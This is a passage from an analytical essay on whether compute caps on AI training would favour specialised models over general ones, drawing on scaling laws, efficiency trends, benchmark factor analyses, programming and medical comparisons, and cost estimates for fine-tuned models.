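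| Training compute | Specialist's loss above the floor | Generalist's loss above the floor | Better at tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.81 | 0.93 | Specialist |
| 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.74 | 0.74 | Nearly equal |
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.68 | 0.48 | Generalist |

With a budget of 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the specialist can have 10 billion parameters and train once on all 10 billion tax-law tokens. The generalist does best with about 600 million parameters and 165 billion tokens. About 8 billion of those tokens concern tax law, and the other 157 billion help as much as another 16 billion tax-law tokens would. The generalist therefore has more useful data than the specialist, but not enough to make up for its smaller model.

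The specialist has no more tax law to train on, so it can use extra compute only to build a bigger model, which can never bring its loss below 0.65. The generalist can use extra compute to train on more text. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP, its model has trained on over two trillion tokens, and the general text helps it far more than all the tax law in existence.

Longpre and colleagues calculate useful data in much the same way, weighting text in other languages and counting repeated text for less and less. Their method still gives repetition some value, so the example slightly understates the specialist's useful data. The example also favours the generalist in two ways. It counts a token from outside the domain as a tenth of a domain token, which would correspond to a transfer score of about +0.18 on their scale, higher than the average for the language pairs they measured. It also ignores competition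 for capacity by assuming that the generalist can apply its whole model to tax law.

The crossing point moves when these assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Compute at which the two are equal |
|---|---|
| None | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Twice as much domain data | About 1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The generalist shares its capacity among 20 equal tasks, with the penalty found for languages | About 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
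| Each other token is worth a hundredth of a domain token | About 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Ten times as much domain data | About 2 × 10^23 FLOP |

The capacity penalty multiplies the first term of the generalist's loss by 20^0.11, or about 1.4. This delays the point at which the generalist overtakes the specialist but does not prevent it, because the generalist trains on so much other text that even very weak transfer is enough.

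The amount of domain data matters most. In this formula, the compute at which a generalist ties with the specialist grows with the domain data raised to the power 1.82, so ten times the data takes about 67 times the compute. The specialist would need nearly 900 billion domain tokens to stay ahead under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and about 11 trillion under Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

Few domains have that much text. The web collection that Longpre and colleagues used contained 2.8 trillion unique tokens of English, 363 billion of French and 7.9 billion of Hindi. The formula's exact figures are unreliable so far beyond the models it is based on, but if transfer is positive at all, the caps under discussion are probably much too high to give text specialists an advantage in most subjects.

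### Where the specialist always wins

If transfer is zero, the specialist has the lower loss at every level of compute. A specialist the same size as the generalist can train on at least as much tax law without using compute on other text. The compute saved can go towards more parameters. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the specialist's loss would still be 0.68, while the generalist's would be 0.74. If other subjects interfered with learning tax law, as most second languages interfered with the first at 2 billion parameters, the specialist's lead would be larger.

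The specialist also always does better if domain data are unlimited, because each of its tokens counts in full. The generalist's tokens are worth on average only 0.145 of a domain token, since 5% count in full and 95% count for a tenth. With the same number of parameters and the same compute, a specialist would therefore have about seven times as much useful data. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP, its loss would be 0.34, compared with 0.46 for the generalist.

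Chess meets both conditions fairly well. An engine can play against itself to produce as many games as its developer's computing budget allows, and training it on novels would hardly improve its play. Programming and mathematics come closer to chess than tax law does, since a computer can check many of the answers and developers can generate new problems. An AI system specialising in a rare disease would be much harder to train because there may be only a few thousand patients to learn from.

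A cap is therefore most likely to favour specialists in fields where they can produce their own data. In a field with little data, a tight cap might favour a specialist for a while, but the generalist would overtake it once developers could get enough out of the permitted compute.

### How better methods loosen a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after one year a cap of 6 × 10^20 FLOP would allow models that once needed 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. In the worked example, training at the cap would reach the tie at 3 × 10^21 FLOP after about a year and a half. With the capacity penalty, reaching the tie would take a little over two and a half years.

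The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It covered models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same question with a different method. It combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of ability. A model's likely score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. The paper's estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

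*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives a much higher figure. It covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from post-training. It drew a line through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, the cap in the example would reach the tie in about five to seven months.

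Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* falls between the two, with a severalfold decline each year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 2025 study with Ho, agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

Catch-up progress, which means reaching a level of ability that an earlier model has already reached, may be a poor guide to progress under a cap. Newer models may score well partly because their developers trained for the tests or because the questions had leaked into the training data. Many newer models also reason for longer before they answer, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. Developers who are catching up can also copy from the leader's model, which they couldn't do if a cap had prevented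 anyone from building it.

Some improvements also bring little benefit, or even do harm, until developers scale them up. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts the compute that large models need by a factor of 10 to 50. A very low cap would therefore slow progress as well as limit model size. This matters less for caps of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, which still allow very large training runs.

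Three to ten times a year seems a reasonable range for planning, though the evidence is poor and the true rate under a cap could fall outside it. Even at the lower end, a government that wanted to keep capability constant would have to cut its compute limit by two thirds every year, so a limit of 10^27 FLOP would fall to less than 4 × 10^25 after three years. At tenfold a year, it would have to fall to 10^24 over the same period.

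Faster progress may not always favour generalists. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Better general data would help the generalist, but a larger supply of good tax-law data would help the specialist more. In the worked example, if efficiency tripled each year and useful domain data grew by more than about 83% a year, the crossing point would move away faster than the cap loosened. That might happen in programming, where developers can generate and check new exercises, but it is much less likely in tax law.

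### Learning from models built before the cap

Distillation gives developers another way around a limit on training compute. A company that had trained a very capable model before the cap took effect could use it to write explanations and exercises for a new model. Training the new model might use very little compute, although the new model would benefit from all the training the older one had received.

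The student models that Bengio and colleagues describe needed as few as 1,000 examples, but they had already been pretrained, so the examples probably drew out abilities they mostly already had. A small model with no background in a subject would need far more examples.

How much distillation weakens a cap depends on where the government sets it. If the cap is below the level of existing models, many strong models would still be available to distil from, and some developers have already published their models' parameters for anyone to download. With a cap above every existing model, nobody would have an over-the-cap model to distil from, so distillation could only help other companies catch up with the leader.

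A legal definition of compute that counted only the student's training run would leave out the teacher's compute. Aguirre's total limit might include the teacher's share, but an inspector would need to know where the training data came from, and a meter on the student's chips could not show that.

Distillation can help specialists as well as generalists. A teacher model could generate billions of new tokens about tax law, which would ease the data shortage that limits the specialist in the worked example. If the generated tokens were as good as real ones, doubling the supply would raise the compute needed for a tie by a factor of about three and a half. They would probably be less useful, since the teacher can pass on only what it has learned, including its mistakes.

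However, a company with a broad teacher could just as easily make a broad student. Customers who already liked a general assistant would presumably want a smaller version of it. Distillation therefore weakens the main argument that a cap would make developers specialise, which is that they would have too little compute to train a broad model.

### Small models and extra computation at the time of use

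Small general models are already better than the largest ones of a few years ago. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small and cheap model, scores 1.66, while the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much compute it saved. But the result suggests that developers can fit roughly GPT-4's general ability into a considerably smaller system.

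The evidence that small models achieve this by being good at a few popular tests is fairly weak. A single number for each model explains about 81% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with the most data, so a model that does well on one usually does well on others. However, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence of specialisation, though all of these models are still general-purpose systems.

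A developer can raise a model's ability further without changing the model, by giving it more computation at the time of use to reason at length, try several solutions or check its own work. Reasoning models also need some extra post-training to use the extra computation well. On the same scale, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scores 2.16 at its high setting, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model that does not reason at length before answering, scores 2.09. The small model was trained differently and had more time to reason, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects, but it shows that a model's size may be a poor guide to its ability.

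Answering a question takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 10 billion parameters that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would use about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. It could answer three million such questions before its total reached the 6 × 10^20 FLOP in the worked example. A cap on training would not cover this computation, and Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would allow about 500,000 of these answers every second.

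Narrow models can also benefit from extra computation while answering a question, and a specialised mathematics model may use it better than a general assistant because it can check its answers. Cost limits how much either can use, since the developer pays for the extra reasoning with every question. A bank that checks millions of payments an hour would rather train a good small model once. A research team with one hard problem could afford to let a general model work on it for days instead of waiting for someone to build a specialist.

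## When a narrow skill needs broad training

The tax-law example assumed that a model can learn a subject from material on that subject alone, and that other text only speeds up the learning. But for some skills, a model trained only on the narrow task might never learn it, however much compute its developer used. A cap on general systems could then hold back specialised systems too, because their developers would have to build a fairly broad system first.

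Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this possibility on small networks and tried to extract narrow skills from broader networks. They start from the claim that the most competent AI systems in any field are now general, which describes programming and mathematics fairly well but is too strong for Go or protein structure.

### A skill that networks could not learn on its own

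The experiment uses parity, which is whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. In the "sparse" version of the task, only some positions in the string count, and the network has to learn from examples which positions those are. Finding most of them does not help, because a missing digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. A network that uses 15 of 16 relevant positions is still right only half the time.

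Researchers had already combined many such tasks in one dataset, adding "control" digits that tell the network which task to do. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the mathematics of a simplified network for the case in which the tasks are independent. In their model, the strength of a skill after training time T, as a fraction of full mastery, is

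1/(1 + c × e^(−k × p × T))

where p is the share of training examples that come from that task, and c and k are constants. The skill stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off. Since p and T appear only as a product, a task that makes up a fifth of the data takes five times as long to learn as it would alone. If all skills were like this, training a specialist would always be more efficient than training a generalist.

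Michaud and colleagues made the skills depend on each other. Each of their strings had four control digits and 64 task digits. Four simple tasks each asked for the parity of a different set of four task digits, and a combined task asked for the parity of all 16 of those digits. The researchers trained 40 networks on all five tasks in equal shares and another 40 on the combined task alone.

Of the 40 networks with broad training, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, usually needing no more than 200 million. None of the 40 narrow networks did. Only a fifth of the broad networks' examples came from the combined task, so the narrow networks failed despite about five times as much practice at it.

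This is probably because the simple tasks act as a curriculum. A network that already knows the four simple parities only has to take the parity of those four results. Learning the combined task directly is harder. The number of possible combinations shows roughly how much harder, since there are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

A network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) can compute the simple parities in the first and combine them in the second. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task, and they took much longer. Even these did better than the narrow networks, so the broad data probably helped in some other way too.

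This is good evidence that narrow training can fail completely, but weak evidence of how often it does so on real tasks. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Parity is also an extreme case because a nearly correct method does no better than guessing. A model that has learned only part of contract law will still predict legal text better than one that has learned none of it, so it can improve gradually.

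The helpful data in the experiment was not very broad. Each simple task was a component of the combined task, and the comparison did not test whether unrelated tasks would help. The networks needed the skill's prerequisites. Nayak and Varshney similarly assume in their theory that advanced skills build on simpler ones. A developer who knew every prerequisite of legal reasoning could in principle teach a model only those.

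Nobody has a list of everything a model must learn before it can handle law or medicine, so a large general collection of text is a convenient way to cover most of it. When Bloomberg trained a financial language model, BloombergGPT, from scratch in 2023, roughly half of the training text was general.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer who must build a general model first might still extract a narrow one from it. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, since the developer could delete the neurons for other skills. Michaud and colleagues tried this method, called pruning. They measured how much removing each neuron changed a network's error on the wanted task, then deleted the neurons that made the least difference.

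They first used small networks trained on two separate families of parity tasks, and tried to remove one skill while keeping the other. Performance on the wanted tasks fell quickly as they deleted neurons, although 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could while preserving the wanted skill, they could often still recover some of the unwanted one. The number of neurons the two skills shared varied a lot between networks. Extra training that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons solved the problem in at least some of these small networks.

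The team then took Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and tried to make smaller models that predict code in the programming language Python. They compared three methods:

- pruning the general model and then training it further on Python
- training a small model from scratch on Python
- distilling a small model from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Pruning gave the best results for a given model size and amount of data. But after further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no separate set of neurons for Python, or at least none that the method could find.

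Like Longpre and colleagues' test of tuned models, this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the general model. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not tune the language-model experiments carefully or test the pruned models on anything but Python. The pruned models were smaller, but they may have kept many of the general model's other abilities.

Under a cap, a specialist pruned or tuned from a legal general model would inherit whatever prerequisites that model had learned. If the best legal general model lacked a prerequisite for the final task, the developer would have to teach it another way, and the parity experiment suggests that more practice at the final task might not be enough.

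Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for narrow AI depend on why current models are so general. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want into a smaller model. But if its abilities come mostly from a single general method, an equally strong narrow system may be very hard to build.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

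Test scores provide some indirect evidence on this. Models that score higher on one test usually score higher on others, which is why Ho and colleagues could place every model on a single scale of ability. If a model's skills were largely separate, its chemistry score would be little help in predicting its programming score.

Researchers often measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to 77 language models that had only been pretrained. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. One such sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%.

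Within each family of models, this common factor rose in line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × ln C + ν

where S is the common factor, C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants for that family. This was true even of StarCoder, a family trained on computer code. By this formula, a rule that halved the compute of a model would lower S by θ × ln 2, and the model's scores on nearly all the tests would fall with it.

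Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses newer and more varied tests and finds that the first factor explains about half of the variation. A second factor, only borderline significant, mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI has also compared how different tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

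These correlations arise partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Scores on two tests will therefore tend to correlate across several years of models, even if the tests measure unrelated skills. Epoch AI gives the example of a dataset that runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, two models that would rank the same way on almost any test.

The common factor may also be getting weaker. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that across four tests the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

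Companies can move a model some way from the common trend. The programming strength that Ho and colleagues noticed in Claude models has lasted through most generations, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general level.

### What a cap on the common factor would do

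Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out a formula that helps to show how a cap could affect many skills at once. It predicts a model's score on a test as

1/(1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is now the model's general capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that a cap keeps C 10 points below the level it would otherwise have reached. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

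| Difficulty of the test | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points below the uncapped model's capability | 88% | 50% |
| Equal to the uncapped model's capability | 50% | 12% |
| 10 points above the uncapped model's capability | 12% | 2% |

The cap lowers scores on every test, including those in law, chemistry and programming. A government could not use it to limit hacking skills without also limiting medical reasoning.

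Whether specialists could avoid this depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can improve that performance only by raising the underlying ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

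Pachocki's view that skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged from general progress fits the deep world better. If he is right, a cap on general capability would also limit specialists in those fields. The cap would then be more effective against dangerous specialists, but it would also weaken the useful ones its supporters want to keep. In a contingent world, a company could hold a model's general level under the limit and keep improving the one skill it sold.

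Epoch AI sees the pattern in Claude's scores as slight evidence for the contingent world. It thinks the large sums companies spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills.

The scores come almost entirely from language models trained on similar text, so the correlations between them show only that these models' skills have risen together so far. They do not rule out other ways to build a strong specialist. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays Go far better than people and does nothing else, would score nothing on any of these tests.

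### Programming and mathematics contests

Direct comparisons between specialists and generalists are more useful. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. OpenAI built one of them, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. To make it, the company gave its general reasoning model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a strategy designed by people.

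The strategy split each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier contests.

OpenAI used no such strategy for o3, a later general model. It generated 1,024 answers to each whole problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. The table also gives ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website.

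| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1, general | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3, general | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold-medal threshold was about 360 points. o3 passed it, while o1-ioi passed it only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. o3 had also learned some of the specialist's methods without being told to. For example, it often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

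The general and specialised systems in this comparison belonged to different generations, which complicates the common reading that general models beat specialised ones. o3 had much more training compute than o1, and OpenAI tested it on the 2024 problems after the contest. The specialist, o1-ioi, shared a base model with o1 and was rated 541 points higher. o3, the next general model, was rated 510 points above o1-ioi.

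A cap might stop developers from building that next general model. The specialist would then keep its lead, and companies would have a better reason to pay for one. So the o1-ioi comparison somewhat supports the claim that a cap would favour specialised systems, even though the generalist won. But o1-ioi was a derived specialist, so the systems that benefited might still be quite broad.

A newer specialist has done much better. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started from two of Nvidia's general models, one small and one large. They trained both on worked solutions written by other companies' general models, and also trained the small one with reinforcement learning. The scores below are for a single attempt at each IOI 2025 problem.

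| Model | Score on IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Small general model | 21.7% |
| Small specialist, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.5% |
| Large general model | 45.5% |
| Large specialist, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| Large specialist, taught by GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% |

Specialisation made up for a large difference in size. The small specialist uses about 3 billion parameters per token, yet it beat the large general model, which uses 55 billion. However, no specialist matched the general model that had taught it.

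The specialists gained much more from repeated attempts. In each of five rounds, the system wrote up to 200 programs, submitted 10 of them and used their scores to improve the next batch. This brought the large specialist to 502 points out of 600 on IOI 2025.

The team then ran an improved version during IOI 2026, under the same time limits, submission limits and internet ban as the human contestants. It scored 535.4, ahead of the best human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Repeated attempts could presumably help a general model too, so the result does not show how much specialisation contributed.

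Adapting the system to the contest itself probably mattered less. Ficek and colleagues later ran their standard procedure five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. The contest version scored about 14 points above that average, but one of the standard runs scored higher.

Mathematics has moved in a similar direction. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, specialised systems that worked mostly in formal languages a computer can check. In 2025 a version of the company's general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. The problems were different and a year of progress separated the systems, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between o1-ioi and o3.

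### Medical questions

The evidence from medicine is less consistent. *HIVMedQA* (2025) tested how well language models answer doctors' questions about HIV care. Models with extra medical training did not beat general ones, except for MedGemma, which often came second. The paper suggests that training heavily on medical text can weaken the broad language ability a model needs for ambiguous cases. Medical texts also tend to be formal and leave out much of the conversation and routine of clinical work.

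Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite for a finished product. They compared OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for doctors, with three general models. The main test used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during their work. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons between pairs of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer.

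The main measure was the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the results were:

| System | Wins minus losses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness and how easily doctors could verify its answers. Its largest lead was in source quality, at 38.8 points.

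This may overstate OpenEvidence's advantage. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the survey, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, and its accuracy score fell to +14.1 on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark. Answer length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result, since its answers were shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Still, OpenEvidence stayed ahead in all these checks, so its lead is probably real.

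The comparison was between products, so it is weaker evidence about narrow models. A service can win by finding better sources and presenting them the way doctors prefer, even if its underlying model is very broad. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to engineering and customisation, and they do not claim that general models cannot do the job.

Researchers still disagree about whether general or specialised systems are better. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites two papers that, judging by their titles, take different positions. One reports that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and the other replies that limited benchmarks constrain that conclusion. Both could be right, since a general model might do better on exam questions while a specialised service gives more useful answers to a doctor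 treating a patient.

### Where specialists keep their lead

Specialised AI systems are most secure on problems that have little to do with text. Chess engines, which can produce their own training data, are the clearest case. A weather model can learn from decades of gridded measurements, and its developer can check a forecast against the actual weather a day later. Training the model on every meteorology book would add few of the numbers it needs.

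Protein structure fits this pattern slightly less well, because checking a prediction for a protein that nobody has measured may take an expensive experiment. But laboratories have published very large collections of protein sequences and measured structures, and researchers can cheaply test a model on known structures kept out of its training. The data are also highly structured and unlike ordinary prose, so a model trained on a great deal of literature has no obvious advantage.

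Programming shows that a skill can need broad training even when its results are easy to check. Contest problems are described in writing, and solving them takes reading, mathematics and planning. Broad training helps with all of these, which is probably why specialised programming models start from general ones and why new general models keep overtaking the specialised ones.

Answers in medicine and law are mostly text as well, and they cost much more to check. Feng and colleagues needed 149 physicians to judge fewer than 1,200 pairs. A developer cannot easily repeat that test a million times to train a specialist, so it must rely heavily on what a general model has already learned.

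A cap on general models would therefore have little effect on chess engines, weather models or protein models, if they stayed within any compute limit. In programming, law and medicine, it would probably lead companies to work harder on tuning the best general model they could legally use. Their products might keep a lead for years, since no stronger general model would replace them, but most would be specialised only in what they offered users, and the underlying model would still be general.

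## The costs of many specialised systems and of one general system

Even where a specialised system can match a general one, a company will build it only if it expects to make a profit. It has to recover what it spends on data, training and testing before a better or cheaper system appears. Researchers were debating whether specialised systems would be worth the cost almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

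### Drexler's services and Ngo's objections

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing set of services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources. In time the services cover nearly everything people do, including developing new services. Drexler treats general intelligence as a property of the whole set, so nobody needs to build a single program that can do everything. A user with an unusual task could ask the development services to make a new tool for it.

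Drexler also claims that developers can best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, and that a single general agent would add little value. If he is right, specialised systems should win customers even without a cap.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that beat people at nearly everything. But he doubted that a collection of services could compete with a unified system for long.

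Many tasks are hard to divide among specialised systems. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another wrote the comments. Developers could let the parts of a system learn how to work together, which often performs better than a design that people impose. However, they might then be unable to say what each part did, and Drexler's model requires every service to have a known task.

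Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read closely and reason about evidence, building those abilities twice is wasteful. People also pick up new tasks quickly, whereas a service trained on one task needs retraining for the next. A system that learned as fast as people do would avoid that retraining, but Ngo thought it would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

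His point about learning new tasks has held up especially well. Users of current chatbots routinely describe a new task in a sentence or two and get a usable result without retraining the model.

### One expensive model and many cheap adaptations

Developers now usually build services by adapting a large general-purpose model, often called a foundation model, so most of the cost goes into the shared model. When Drexler wrote, it was natural to imagine them training each service from scratch.

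Suppose that training a specialist from scratch costs F, training a foundation model costs G, and adapting the foundation model to one task costs a. Covering n tasks costs n × F with separate models and G + n × a with a shared one. The shared model is cheaper when

n > G/(F − a)

If F is $50 million, G is $1 billion and a is $1 million, the shared model is cheaper for 21 tasks or more. For 200 tasks, separate models would cost $10 billion and the shared model would cost $1.2 billion. These figures are invented, but the gap would be wide under most realistic assumptions, because the economy has a great many tasks and adaptation is cheap.

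A compute cap could strengthen the case for sharing one model across tasks. If the cap limited the largest permitted model to a training cost of $200 million, a developer would need only five tasks to justify building one.

Only a few companies can afford G, so many of the specialised products on sale are built from the same few models. Four years after his report, Drexler thought that his abstract model still fitted the facts, but he acknowledged that language models had developed very differently from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He observed that companies still tuned and instructed these models for particular jobs, and that general ability made this easier.

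Drexler's services have therefore arrived mostly as products. Each offers its users a few functions, but the model behind it is often general.

Companies still have a reason to make the model itself smaller and narrower, because a large general model costs more to run. A company that wants an AI chief executive might be willing to pay for as much breadth as it could get, but one that translates product labels with such a model pays for a lot of ability it never uses.

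### What it costs to build a specialist

Training can be a very small part of the cost. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, built a tool that reads radiologists' reports on head scans and records whether a brain haemorrhage is acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a general model that Google lets anyone download, on 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o.

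On 100 test reports, the tuned model scored 0.845 and GPT-4o scored 0.850 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemma scored 0.667 without tuning. Labelling the training reports cost $4.88 and the final training run cost $1.17, about $6 in total.

It was this cheap because Google and OpenAI had already paid for the general models. The $6 also excludes the doctors' time. A hospital would need expert-labelled test reports whichever model it used, but the team used another 100 reports for validation, to guide the tuning. A junior doctor labelled each of these and a senior doctor checked the label. If each reading took two minutes and a doctor's time cost $150 an hour, those 200 readings would cost $1,000.

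Failed attempts add to the cost too. Mansuri and colleagues trained 20 versions, and those trained on artificial reports written by GPT-4o did no better than untuned Gemma, even though the artificial reports cost several times as much as labelling real ones. This suggests that generating data may not solve a shortage of domain data, although the team tried only one way of generating it.

Large specialised AI projects can be expensive. A system for contract law might need thousands of hours of lawyers' time to produce examples and check its answers. The developer has to pay for this kind of expert work again in every new field, while the maker of a general model can use much of the same training and testing for all its customers.

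### What each use costs

A smaller model is cheaper to run because it performs fewer calculations for every token. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

The paper argues that AI agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs, such as choosing a tool or extracting data from a document. A company could record the requests its agents send to a large model, remove private information and sort the requests into groups. It could then tune a small model for each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough, and tuning takes a few hours on a graphics chip. The large model would still handle open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a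 survey of the field, recommends much the same arrangement.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells chips for running models on users' own machines, and the paper promotes several of Nvidia's small models and software products. But large models run on Nvidia's chips too, so the company would not obviously gain if small ones replaced them. The paper also says that its views are the researchers' own.

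A bigger weakness is that much of the evidence compares small general models with large general models. For example, the paper cites Microsoft's Phi-3 small, a general model with 7 billion parameters that matches some models ten times its size on several tests. The saving comes from the model's small size, so a buyer can get much of it from a small general model without building anything.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares the cost of running open models on a company's own hardware with the prices of five commercial services. Magistral Small, an open general model, runs on a chip that costs about $2,000, and the purchase pays for itself in 0.4 to 3 months. The model scored about 12% below GPT-5 in the comparison but roughly equalled Claude 4 Sonnet.

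Savings like these depend on keeping the hardware busy. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates how long the hardware takes to pay for itself when a team uses 30 million tokens a day. Halving daily use doubles that time. At one million tokens a day, the payback time in one of the paper's comparisons is 8,772 days, or about 24 years.

The radiology tool has the same problem. Mansuri and colleagues put its running cost at $0.00016 per report, against $0.0024 for GPT-4o, and calculate that about 900 reports a year would cover the $6 over three years. Their running cost assumes an $8,000 chip that runs 4,000 hours a year, long enough to read 18 million reports. A hospital that bought the chip for this task alone would need to process roughly 1.1 million reports a year before the tool became cheaper than GPT-4o. A cheaper chip would lower that number, and a hospital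 with spare time on an existing chip could ignore it.

Even then, the saving on 900 reports is about $2 a year. The team's other reasons for preferring a local model seem much more persuasive for a hospital. Patient data never leave the building, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model after the hospital has tested it.

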